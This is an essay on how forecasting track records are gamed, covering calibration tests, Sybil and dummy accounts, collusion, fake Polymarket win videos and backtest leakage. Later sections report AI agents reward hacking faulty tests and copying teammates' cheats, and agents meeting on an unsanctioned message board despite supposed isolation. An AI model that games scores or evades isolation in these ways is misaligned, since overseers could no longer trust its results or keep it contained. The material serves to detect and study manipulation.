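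A script could do all this in a few lines, using only its own past forecasts and whether it rained. Its forecasts would be worse than always saying 50%. If every day is a toss-up, saying 25% or 75% has an expected Brier score of 0.3125, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that a calibrated procedure remains calibrated under every bounded proper scoring rule, so measuring calibration with a different formula doesn't expose the trick. They also show that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret, meaning that no other fixed way of responding to those forecasts would have served them better in the long run. Ann's customers are right to treat every day alike, given what she tells them, while Ben's customers can leave their umbrellas at home three days out of four.

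### Harder tests

A tester might respond by also requiring calibration on weekends, after dry spells, and in each month of the year. According to *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, a forecaster who knows the list of such tests can pass all of them at once, even if the list is infinite.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended this result far beyond calibration. It applies to any test that examines a series of forecasts and outcomes and returns a pass or a fail, provided that a forecaster who announces the actual probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the weather. (Without this condition, a tester could fail everybody.) A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass such a test about 95% of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be.

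The proof uses a game in which Nature chooses the weather and an impostor chooses the forecasts. Either may choose at random, and the impostor wins by passing the test. First suppose that Nature has to reveal its odds before the impostor moves. The impostor then announces those odds, and because they are true, the test passes them at least 95% of the time.

In the real situation, the impostor must forecast without seeing Nature's odds. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, applies to games like this one, where one side's gain is the other side's loss. Under certain technical conditions, a player who can randomise can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows the opponent's odds can always at least break even on average, and a player who knows nothing can do the same by playing each move a third of the time.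 So the impostor must have some randomised forecasting method that passes the test about 95% of the time against every possible sequence of weather.

The theorem proves that the recipe exists without providing it, but in easy cases one can write it down. Pomatto considers a test that passes a forecaster whose theory gave the observed outcomes a higher probability than a rival theory did. Suppose that under the rival theory, ten days of weather are ten fair coin tosses, so each of the 1,024 possible sequences has a probability of 1/1,024. The impostor secretly picks one sequence at random, gives it a probability of zero, and gives each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. This theory beats the rival on every sequence except the one ruled out, so the impostor passes with a probability of 1,023 in 1,024 without having learned anything about rain.

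Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, prove that the result holds even with unlimited data, for any truth-passing test that uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. Fining forecasters who fail doesn't help the tester either, because if a true expert would accept the risk of a fine, an ignorant forecaster would too, however large the fine.

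The impostor needs to know the test, because no single recipe can pass every test of this kind. A tester who keeps the method secret therefore has some defence. A forecasting site that publishes its scoring rules gives up this defence, usually for good reasons. Choosing among several tests at random gives no protection if the impostor knows the odds of each being chosen. Manipulating a test can also take a great deal of computation. Olszewski and Sandroni cite work by Fortnow and Vohra on one such test.

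### Forecasts for days that never come

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that forecasters without knowledge cannot reliably pass, but it requires much more information from the forecaster. Before the first day, the forecaster must submit a complete theory, meaning a probability of rain for every day given every possible sequence of weather up to that day. For ten days, this requires 1,023 forecasts instead of ten. For thirty days, it requires more than a billion, nearly all of them for sequences that will never occur.

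Pomatto's simplified version, which uses swans instead of rain, shows why the extra forecasts matter. For each theory, the tester finds the shortest run of white swans such that the theory gives less than a 5% chance to a run at least that long followed eventually by a black swan. If the theory gives each swan an independent 90% chance of being white, the run is 29 swans, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. The tester rejects the theory if the first 29 swans are white and a black one appears later. A forecaster whose theory is true has less than a 5% chance of being rejected.

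An impostor who draws a theory at random from a list is certain to be exposed in at least one possible future, because each theory has its own cut-off. If the longest cut-off is 200, then 200 white swans followed by a black one would refute every theory on the list. Someone who announces only the probability for the next swan never commits to a cut-off that the tester could check.

Olszewski and Sandroni themselves say that this is a modest achievement. They do not claim that an ignorant forecaster will probably fail the test or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not recommend the test.

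Still, an AI agent could meet the demand more easily than a person. If the agent didn't depend on live searches, the tester could keep a frozen copy of its program, which would give a forecast for any history fed into it. The tester could then try invented histories as well as the real one, and look for forecasts that are inconsistent with each other.

### Rivals who know more

If there is more than one forecaster, a tester can also use "cross-calibration", which Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*. This test groups the days by what all the forecasters said and checks each forecast against the outcomes in that group. Take the days on which one expert gave a 40% chance of higher unemployment and another gave 30%. Unemployment can't have risen on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if the two keep disagreeing in this way, at least one of them will fail the test.

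This catches Ann once Ben also makes forecasts, because on the days when she says 30% and he says 90%, it rains nine times out of ten.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert always passes, whatever the others do, and that when a true expert is present, a false expert fails under all but a "small" set of possible processes. "Small" is a technical term from topology and doesn't mean improbable. Without a true expert, a stricter version of the test still stops two false experts from both passing, again except on a small set of processes, but it can fail some true experts. It also works only if the false experts randomise independently. If they coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and pass, which is a serious limitation when one operator may control both.

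Comparing forecasters' scores reveals more than comparing whether they pass a test. A test that must pass anyone who states the true chances has to do so even when the weather is pure chance, so it can't require any resolution, and an impostor only has to meet that standard. When scores are compared, an impostor loses to a rival who states the true chance by the squared gap between their forecasts, on average. Squares are never negative, so overestimates on some days can't make up for underestimates on others, as they can in a calibration test. Randomising adds the variance of the forecasts to the loss, so Ann can't use it to recover the 0.12 a day she loses to Ben on average.

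Barreras and Riascos turn this into a contract in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2016). Each forecaster receives an amount proportional to the rival's Brier score minus their own, plus a small bonus. If the rate is $1,000 per unit of Brier score and the bonus is $50, anyone who knows the true probability expects at least $50. Someone who thinks the true chance could be either 30% or 90% is safest answering 60%, which is off by 30 percentage points in both cases. Against a rival who knows the truth, that answer has an expected loss of $90, or $40 after the bonus, so someone who judges offers by the worst case will refuse the contract.

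Less cautious people might sign anyway, and so might an operator who can abandon the account when it loses. The contract also fails when two ignorant rivals submit identical forecasts, since their scores cancel and both collect the bonus.

Without a rival, a contract has to rely on something else that experts can do and charlatans can't. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) suggest that this could be learning more about the event. They prove that if experts can't learn anything after signing, any contract that every expert would accept is also acceptable to every charlatan. But suppose an event has either a 25% or a 75% chance, and after signing, an expert can pay for a pilot study that picks the right figure three times out of four. The forecaster gets a fee, names the outcome that seems less likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. A charlatan who finds both figures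 equally plausible will pay the penalty half the time, while an expert who runs the study will pay it three-eighths of the time.

If the penalty is $800 and a study costs $40, the charlatan expects to pay $400 and the expert $340. With a fee of $370, the expert can expect to gain $30 and the charlatan to lose the same amount. Charlatans who are already confident, rightly or wrongly, will still sign, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter all of them.

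The advantage of scores over pass marks can disappear when only first place counts, because gamblers then tend to finish ahead of honest forecasters. Longer contests usually help, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes one in which they don't. A hidden fair toss decides at the start whether every coin in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. The honest forecast before any flip is 50%, with an expected log score of −0.693 per flip. Someone who forecasts two-thirds for every flip expects −0.637 if that is the true chance and −0.868 if it isn't, which is worse on average. But if one entrant forecasts two-thirds throughout and another forecasts one-third, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster in a long series.

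### Scoring a "may"

All of these methods need numbers, and most public statements don't contain any. According to Good Judgment's text on vague wording, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, an adviser wrote before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 that the plan had a "fair chance" of success. He later said he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy took the phrase to mean better odds than that. Any system for tracking the reliability of public figures, such as the one in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), would need a rule for handling phrases like this.

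A language model can translate hedging words into probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used a Llama 4 model as the judge for this task. To test how the judge interpreted these words, the researchers gave it sentences in which somebody "believes it is [hedging word] that" some everyday fact is true. The facts were impossible to verify, so the judge had to rely on the wording alone.

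When readers could reasonably take a phrase in several ways, the judge could average over the readings, but the result depends on whether the judge averages before or after scoring. Suppose "may" could mean 20%, 45% or 70%. If the judge averages these first, the statement becomes a forecast of 45%, and its Brier score is 0.3025 if the event happens. If the judge scores each reading separately and then averages the scores, the result is about 0.344. The difference of 0.042 is the variance of the readings, and it is the same whether or not the event happens. Only scoring first therefore penalizes the speaker for being vague.

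Even the stricter method rewards dull statements, just as a plain average of Brier scores rewards easy questions. "Ministers from the two countries will criticise each other next year" is 98% likely on any reading, so its expected score is about 0.02. "The two countries will probably sign a trade deal by June" has a worse expected score, 0.24, even if the forecaster correctly puts the chance at 60% when everyone else says 30%. An agent that learned from this judge would soon favour obvious predictions like the first.

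Subtracting the difficulty would help here too. The remark about the ministers would then earn nothing, and the trade forecast would earn 0.3² = 0.09. But most public statements have no market price to subtract, so the judge would have to estimate, without knowing the outcome, what an informed reader would have said beforehand. Otherwise, hindsight would make a good forecast look obvious.

Language models don't yet seem to hedge in a way that would help such a judge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites two 2025 studies. Ulmer and colleagues found that models favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing doubt, and Eikema and colleagues found that models use hedging words inconsistently. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how informative unprompted hedges are. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but about three-quarters of the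 wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging scored 0.56 for telling right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1.

The same experiment included questions that left out a crucial detail, so a model had to guess what the question referred to. Of 471 attempts to answer them, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. A judge scoring the other 444 would have to supply the missing detail itself, and its choice could decide whether each answer counted as right.

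## One operator with many accounts

The methods described so far need only one account. An operator with several Sybil accounts can also keep whichever account gets lucky, use bad forecasts from some accounts to make another look better, or coordinate what the accounts report. These methods work even if the accounts never rate or praise each other.

### Keeping the lucky account

Suppose an operator opens 1,024 accounts and each guesses ten coin flips at random. Each account has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. The chance that every account makes at least one mistake is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴, or about 37%, so the operator has about a 63% chance of having at least one account with a perfect record.

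Planning the guesses works better. Ten flips can come out in 1,024 ways, so if 1,024 accounts each guess a different sequence, one is certain to get all ten right. Ten others will get nine right, and 45 will get eight. An operator who abandons each account after its first mistake needs only 2,046 guesses.

The perfect account wouldn't impress a reader who knew about the other 1,023, but a reader who sees only that account can't correct for the others without knowing how many there were. In a simple example, a series of questions are toss-ups to almost everyone, but one newcomer in a hundred is an expert who has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The rest guess. If every newcomer has one account, ten correct answers out of ten raise the chance that the account's owner is an expert from 1% to about 78%. If each guesser secretly runs 32 accounts and shows the best, the chance is about 10%.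 With 1,024 accounts per guesser, it is about 0.5%, so the perfect record should make the reader slightly less confident than before, because a guesser can then show one 63% of the time, while an honest expert with one account can do so only 35% of the time.

Longer records help, since each extra question doubles the number of accounts needed to guarantee one perfect record. But an operator can top a leaderboard without a perfect record. Suppose fifty bots have no skill, and their average peer scores over 40 questions differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of fifty independent draws is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the operator can expect to own a bot with an average of about +11. Over 160 questions, the standard deviation and the best bot's lead would both halve. Metaculus' adjustment for records shorter than 40 questions doesn't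 reduce this lead, because all fifty bots can answer 40.

### Funds that grew up in private

Mutual fund companies have done something similar with real money. In a practice called incubation, a company starts several funds privately and later opens some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) compared incubated funds with non-incubated funds.

*Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from the Darden School of Business, explains that the private funds were hard to find because they had no ticker symbols and often didn't appear in commercial databases. But a company that wanted to advertise a fund's earlier returns had to file them with the American securities regulator, and Evans found the funds in those filings. Almost a quarter of new funds from 1996 to 2005, the period the study covered, had started in incubation.

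During incubation, the funds outperformed the others by 3.5% after adjustment for risk. After they opened to the public, they attracted more money but no longer outperformed. The Darden School article describes one company that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but it performed only modestly once it was public.

If the companies had been identifying skilled managers, some of the lead should have lasted. But luck may not explain all of the reversal. According to *Star Creation*, a legal analysis of the practice, some companies also subsidised their incubated funds and stopped once the public had invested. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found a similar average lead, of up to 3.41% a year, but also found that many of the funds released to the public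 had underperformed in private. These tended to be in categories that attract a lot of money anyway.

In *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (2009), Evans found that companies were more likely to open incubated funds to the public if the funds had higher total returns, while risk-adjusted returns made no difference. Total return is easier to advertise, and a fund can raise it just by taking more risk.

Evans also tested ways of removing the bias from the data. Filtering by a fund's age or by the date it got its ticker symbol worked, but leaving out small funds didn't. Readers of forecasting records can likewise ignore everything an account did before it came to public notice. The strictest version is to count only forecasts made from the day they choose the forecaster, since luck in the earlier record can't carry over to later questions.

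### Making everyone else look worse

Scoring forecasters against each other reduces the reward for picking easy questions, but it also lets an operator improve one account's score by adding others that forecast badly. Suppose an operator's main account and ten honest forecasters all have a Brier score of 0.20 on a question, so the main account's relative Brier score is 0. The operator now adds ten dummy accounts that score 0.60. The average of the other twenty accounts rises to 0.40, and the main account's relative score improves from 0 to −0.20 (lower is better), even though its forecast hasn't changed.

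The operator can expect the dummy accounts to score badly without knowing the outcome. If the operator believes an event is 28% likely and uses that forecast for the main account, a dummy account that forecasts 91% has an expected Brier score of 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.63², or about 0.60.

Metaculus' peer score formula has the same weakness. If the main account and ten honest forecasters all forecast 70%, everyone scores zero. If the operator then adds ten dummy accounts that forecast 10%, the main account scores about +97 when the event happens and −55 when it doesn't. If 70% is the correct probability, the main account's expected score is about 52 points, even though its operator knows no more than the ten honest forecasters.

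Sempere and Lawsen, who describe this attack, point out that it also raises the scores of honest people who answered the same question. The main account overtakes only those who didn't answer, so the operator does best by placing dummy accounts on questions that few rivals have answered. When everyone has to answer the same questions, the dummies raise all the honest forecasters' scores and leave their ranking unchanged.

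Comparing each forecaster with the median, as Good Judgment Open's par score did, gives some protection too. Nine dummy accounts at 0.60 can't move the median of a group with ten honest forecasters at 0.20. A tenth dummy moves it to 0.40, so this works only while honest accounts are in the majority.

### Agreeing on a number

A bot that copies the average forecast beats the forecasters it copies, and forecasters can gain the same advantage by colluding. If two forecasters believe an event is 20% and 60% likely but both report 40%, their combined Brier penalty falls by 0.08 whether or not the event happens, from 0.80 to 0.72 if it does and from 0.40 to 0.32 if it doesn't.

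The saving is the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and the average, here 0.2² + 0.2². It is the same whatever the outcome, so they take no risk. It grows with the square of the gap between their beliefs, so two forecasters at 20% and 80% save nine times as much as two at 40% and 60%.

Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage, a finance term for riskless profit. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster acting alone gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly. Chun and Shachter prove that on yes-or-no questions, every such rule lets forecasters who disagree gain by coordinating. The best joint report isn't always their average. Under one common alternative to the Brier score, two forecasters at 10% and 40% are certain to gain if both report 27.5%, but not if both report 25%.

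They also show that the forecasters don't need to know about the scheme. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each forecaster earns a dollar minus their Brier score for predicting rain. Three people who believe the chance is 20%, 40% and 60% would earn $1.84 together if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. A web portal could collect their forecasts, submit 40% for all three, and receive $1.92 or $2.52. After paying its users exactly what they would have earned, the portal keeps eight cents whether or not it rains, even if its operator knows nothing about the weather.

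When payments are relative and add up to zero, the coalition's profit comes from the people outside it, so a coalition that includes everybody makes no profit. Chun and Shachter find that the profit is therefore largest when coalition members hold half of the money at stake.

An operator gains little from averaging forecasts across accounts that all run the same model with the same information, and more from averaging models that disagree. If every account reports the average, a client who wants only that average may lose nothing, but the accounts' separate records become misleading. Suppose one model says 60%, another says 20%, and both accounts report 40%. If the events happen 20% of the time, the first model's own forecasts would have an expected Brier score of 0.32, and reporting 40% improves that to 0.20. Someone who then hires the first account for a private question gets the model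 that would have scored 0.32. The two accounts also appear to agree, although their models' forecasts are 40 percentage points apart.

The reader also cannot infer the forecasters' beliefs from their reports. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, calculate that three forecasters who put an event's probability at 40%, 50% and 90% can guarantee themselves a profit by all reporting the same probability, anywhere between 54.6% and 63.7%.

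### What collusion-proof rules give up

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper rule could prevent this. Freeman and colleagues found one that does, provided that no forecast is too close to 0% or 100%, but the payments can be very large. With only five forecasters, all giving probabilities between 10% and 90%, the paper's rough estimate of the largest payment is 10¹³ dollars. The organiser can scale down all the payments, but then forecasters earn almost nothing, whatever they forecast, when the average forecast is near 50%.

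Freeman and colleagues also considered payment schemes in which honesty is one of a forecaster's best options but not necessarily the only one. For example, an organiser could pay a dollar to everyone who gave the correct outcome more than a 50% chance. Forecasters can't gain by colluding, but someone who believes 51% and someone who believes 99% can submit the same report without losing money, so the payments reveal little about who forecasts well. The researchers strengthen the incentive by also paying everyone an amount based on the median forecast. Honesty is then the only safe policy for a forecaster who doesn't know what the others will report, though in many cases a misreport still loses no money.

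Neyman and Roughgarden solved the original problem without restricting the forecasts. With *m* forecasters, each one receives

own score − (*m* − 1)² × the score of the others' average forecast,

plus a small term that closes a loophole. The score here is a version of the Brier score that runs from −1 to 1, with higher being better. Nobody can change the second part of their own payment, so each person acting alone should still be honest. For a group of colluders, the total depends only on the average of their reports, and moving that average costs them money under at least one outcome.

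The drawback is that a forecaster's result depends mostly on other people's forecasts. With eleven forecasters, the multiplier is 100, so if the average forecast of the other ten improves by 0.01, a forecaster loses one point. That is half the difference between the best and worst possible scores for their own forecast.

The rule prevents only guaranteed profits. Edwards (2024) notes in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* that forecasters who accept some risk can still collude under it to raise each forecaster's expected earnings.

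These papers are about money, where an operator has to subtract some accounts' losses from the others' winnings. With reputation, an operator can show clients the best account and never mention the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden's rule would therefore be a poor basis for a leaderboard. It multiplies the effect of other people's errors by 100, so dummy accounts that spoil the average would help the main account far more than under an ordinary relative score.

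### When only first place pays

A prize for the top scorer already gives someone with one account a reason to exaggerate their forecasts. An operator with several accounts can exaggerate in different directions at once.

In a contest with ten unrelated questions, each about an event that is 70% likely, an honest expert would answer 70% every time and expect an average Brier score of 0.21. An account that always answers 100% has a worse expected score, 0.30, but it has a 2.8% chance of a perfect zero, which no honest forecaster can match.

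The operator opens ten more accounts and uses each to forecast 0% on a different question and 100% on the other nine. One of the eleven accounts will be perfect if at most one event fails to happen, which has a probability of about 15%. Another 45 accounts would cover every way in which exactly two events can fail, raising the operator's chance of a perfect score to 38%. The forecasts on all 56 accounts differ from what the operator believes, and the operator abandons the 55 that finish with poor scores.

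Contests can reduce this incentive by having more questions, because the number of combinations to cover grows very quickly. They can also pay for accuracy throughout the ranking instead of only at the top.

Fund companies face a similar temptation during incubation. According to the Darden School article, managers can hold riskier and more concentrated portfolios while the public isn't watching, which makes it more likely that one or two funds will show very high returns. *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds* (2014) found that skewed incubated funds, whose returns depend on a few extreme results, attracted more money after opening and that their average performance declined.

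### More agents than witnesses

Software makes it easy for one operator to run many accounts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 known human operators. That is an average of about 88 agents per operator, though it doesn't show how many the largest operators had. Running many agents isn't misconduct in itself, but a reader who counts a thousand agreeing agents as a thousand separate opinions could be badly wrong.

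The reader could be wrong even if every agent had a different owner. Agents built on the same language model share its training data and its blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *N* forecasters have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. A hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. Adding a thousand more would barely help, since the figure can never exceed 1/*r*.

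This similarity hurts an operator who hopes that one account will get lucky, because fifty copies that give nearly the same answers get nearly the same scores. With a correlation of 0.8 between the fifty skill-less bots' scores, the winner's expected lead falls from about 11 points to 5. Operators can avoid this by instructing the accounts to give different answers, as in the coin-flip scheme.

In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 of the OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, although they were supposed to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. This was not reputation farming, but it means an organiser can't assume that agents are independent just because they were set up separately.

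The other finding comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed them not to write code tailored to the test and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

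When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file with their teammates' earlier code, and the system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work.

Vaid then varied the label on the same piece of cheating code. When the label added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. But the code also showed them a method that worked, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread.

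Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating was less common when honest agents posted warnings. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 12% of agents were cheating in networks with warnings, compared with 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent.

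Most of these agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also varied a lot between models. In one experiment, all 84 agents running the main OpenAI model copied a teammate's accepted cheat. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Both results illustrate the problem with counting witnesses, because each set of 84 agents effectively gave one answer.

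If the same thing happens with public scores, an operator's accounts could all adopt a trick that one of them discovered, without being told to. A shared log showing which forecasts scored well would be enough to spread it. Vaid didn't test this, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem in the large networks.

### One entry per person

Contest organisers mostly rely on rules about who may enter. Metaculus (2025) allows each person to enter a competition once. Anyone who enters again, including with other email addresses, identities or devices, loses all their entries. Bots can't win prizes unless a competition specifically permits them. People may use AI tools, as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding.

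Rules against multiple accounts matter most where a ranking leads to something more valuable than the prize. The investment firm Bridgewater sponsored a tournament with a $30,000 prize pool and planned to contact strong performers about jobs. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) prohibit anyone from controlling more than one active account and require prize recipients to verify their identity.

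The identity check is the strongest of these measures, because it makes it harder for one person to collect several prizes. But it applies only to winners, so it misses dummy accounts that are meant to lose. An operator who keeps the luckiest of fifty accounts can give a real name for that one. To enforce the single-entry rule against the other 49, Metaculus would have to link them to the winner by other evidence, such as how they behave. An operator who wants a reputation more than money could also decline the prize and avoid the check.

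The rule about using one's own judgement is even harder to enforce, because a person's own probability estimate looks the same as one copied from a model.

Metaculus can require more of bots. Its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed one prize-eligible bot per user and no human involvement in the forecasts. Each forecast needed a comment explaining the reasoning. Bot makers also had to share their code or a description of how the bot worked, and let Metaculus staff inspect the code.

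An inspector who reads the code could discover that a bot copies a market price, or that two entries under different names use the same program. But a winning bot's code doesn't show how many other versions its maker entered under other names, or tested in private and never entered. An organiser who has the code could still run the bot on new questions, where its earlier luck wouldn't affect its score.

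## Invented, edited and backdated records

Someone can falsify a track record by inventing results, deleting failures, backdating predictions, or presenting a test on past events as foresight. This differs from showing only the luckiest of fifty bots, because that bot did make the forecasts shown. A better scoring rule doesn't help with falsified records, because the entries it scores are wrong or incomplete.

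### Wins that never happened

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events, had paid social media creators to post videos of bets they never made. TechSpot's *Polymarket paid influencers to fake winning bets* (2026) recounts that the newspaper reviewed 1,105 videos posted by ten creators between December 2025 and mid-May. About 70% showed bets, all of them fake, which the creators had filmed on dummy copies of Polymarket's website.

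One creator, a college student, appeared to win $100,000 by betting that President Trump would say "McDonald's" in January, but the video used footage of Trump from months earlier. More than fifty real accounts placed the same bet, and all lost. Across 118 of the videos, creators claimed nearly $900,000 in winnings on bets that would have lost more than $166,000. Techdirt's *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (2026) describes the Journal's overall total of $1.9 million as winnings, while TechSpot describes it as the amount wagered.

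Creators told the Journal that they sent finished videos to Polymarket, which asked them to reshoot any that were dull or obviously fake. They were paid about $2,000 to $3,000 a month and told not to disclose the arrangement.

Polymarket told the Journal that it was committed to accurate and fair markets, according to The Block's *Polymarket paid creators to stage fake winning bets on dummy sites* (2026). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting "a comprehensive audit of active promotional content".

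The McDonald's video was discredited because it could be compared with the real market's history. A video or screenshot of a win is weak evidence unless it identifies an account and viewers look that account up on the real site.

That last condition matters because some fraudsters fake the whole market. In October the cybersecurity company Recorded Future (2026) described three Russian-language crews that supply other criminals with fake prediction markets for a share of the proceeds. One crew advertises more than 3,000 simulated traders across more than 5,000 markets, so a visitor who checks whether other people use the site will see many apparent users.

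The sites can also give victims a false record of their own. IntelFusions' *Russian-speaking scam crews clone Polymarket to trap bettors* (2026) describes one crew's code, which lets the operator set each victim's chance of winning anywhere from 0 to 100%. Someone who wins five even bets in a row, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by luck, might reasonably start to believe in their own skill and deposit more. They discover the fraud when they try to withdraw the money.

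One crew claimed about $10.97 million in deposits between May and September. Recorded Future could not verify the figure. The crew may have invented it too, since crews need to impress the criminals they recruit.

People ran both operations, though the fraud crews used AI, mainly to chat with victims and produce promotional material, and probably to write some of the code. Automation would make the rest cheaper too. If all ten of Polymarket's creators worked for the full five and a half months, their pay came to between $110,000 and $165,000, or roughly $100 to $150 a video. Generated video could cost far less, and language models could write plausible histories for thousands of simulated traders and answer questions in their names.

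Automation wouldn't make it much cheaper to add a win to the real market's history, because someone still has to place a real bet. An operator could bet on both sides from two accounts and show only the winning account, but the bets in that record would be real.

### Deleted failures

Germany won the 2014 World Cup final 1–0 against Argentina, with a goal by Mario Götze in extra time. A Twitter account appeared to have predicted the result. Its owner had posted many predictions and deleted the ones that turned out wrong.

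Posting every likely outcome and deleting the wrong ones takes few posts if each post makes a single claim. Suppose someone wants to appear to have predicted a match's winner, score, scorer and whether it goes to extra time. With two teams, ten likely scores, 46 players in the two squads, and extra time or none, there are 2 × 10 × 46 × 2 = 1,840 combinations. Posting each claim separately takes only 2 + 10 + 46 + 2 = 60 posts. After the match, they delete 56 and keep the four that came true.

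The surviving posts are genuine and their dates are correct, so a reader who checks the dates will find the account even more convincing. To detect the deletions, the reader needs a copy of the account from before the match. Such copies are rare because few people save posts from an unknown account. A script could repeat this for every match of a season until one set of posts attracted attention.

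People also delete evidence of faking. Some of the Polymarket videos disappeared after the Journal began asking questions.

### What a checkable record needs

Disputes about track records often concern people who never wrote down a forecast that anyone could score. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (May 2022), the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for being slow to expect advanced AI, but had not published comparable forecasts himself.

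Jotto999 compared this to a financial pundit who keeps saying that trouble is brewing and that nobody can time a recession, and then takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a forecaster's prestige, people should register their forecasts in advance, word them so clearly that everyone can agree whether the event happened, and attach probabilities. They also need enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

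The number of forecasts a reader needs depends on how large a gap they want to detect between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster says 80% each time, but the events happen only 60% of the time. There is a 17% chance that at least eight out of ten will happen, which would make the forecaster look well calibrated or even underconfident. The chance that at least 40 out of 50 will happen is about 0.2%.

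The comments on the post showed why clear terms matter. Yudkowsky had said that history had treated him better than it had treated Robin Hanson, an economist with whom he once debated the future of AI. One commenter, Zack Davis, supported this by pointing out that Hanson had expected AI to use CYC, a database of facts in a formal language, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models seem to have proved Hanson wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that Hanson had done badly on some points. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly with his idea that a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, because AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Davis conceded that judging old arguments in hindsight was too subjective to count as a track record.

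Other commenters thought the post was unfair. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record. Rob Bensinger thought it was reasonable to ask for forecasts on Metaculus, but too extreme to call someone a con artist for recording them elsewhere. Yudkowsky had, after all, said publicly that his behaviour implied a median date for advanced AI well before 2050. This satisfies the first requirement, but "well before" is vague, and it is only one forecast.

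Jotto999 accepted Kokotajlo's point, crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied" beside it, so readers could see both. This is a good way to correct any record, including a forecaster's. Jotto999 also added a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, after a commenter suspected the post had left it out selectively.

Jotto999 recommended Metaculus partly on the grounds that it removed any risk of cherry-picking or omission. Metaculus prevents people from quietly dropping a forecast after the event, but they can still choose which questions to answer.

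### Tests on past events

A forecaster who registers every prediction may have to wait months or years for the results. Developers of AI systems often avoid the wait with a backtest. They ask a model to forecast events that have already happened, using only what people knew at some earlier date. The score is meaningful only if no information from after that date reaches the model, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* documents several ways such information gets in.

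The choice of questions alone can give the answer away. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer running a backtest in 2025 can use the question only if its answer is already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known by 2025, and the answer must be "no". A model that has the test date can infer this without any information about her health.

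The researchers found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. If a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and answers these ones perfectly, its average improves to about 0.192 on the first dataset and 0.18 on the second. The larger improvement, 0.02, is more than the 0.014 gap between OpenAI's o3 and each of the two earlier results in the comparison described under "Choosing easy questions".

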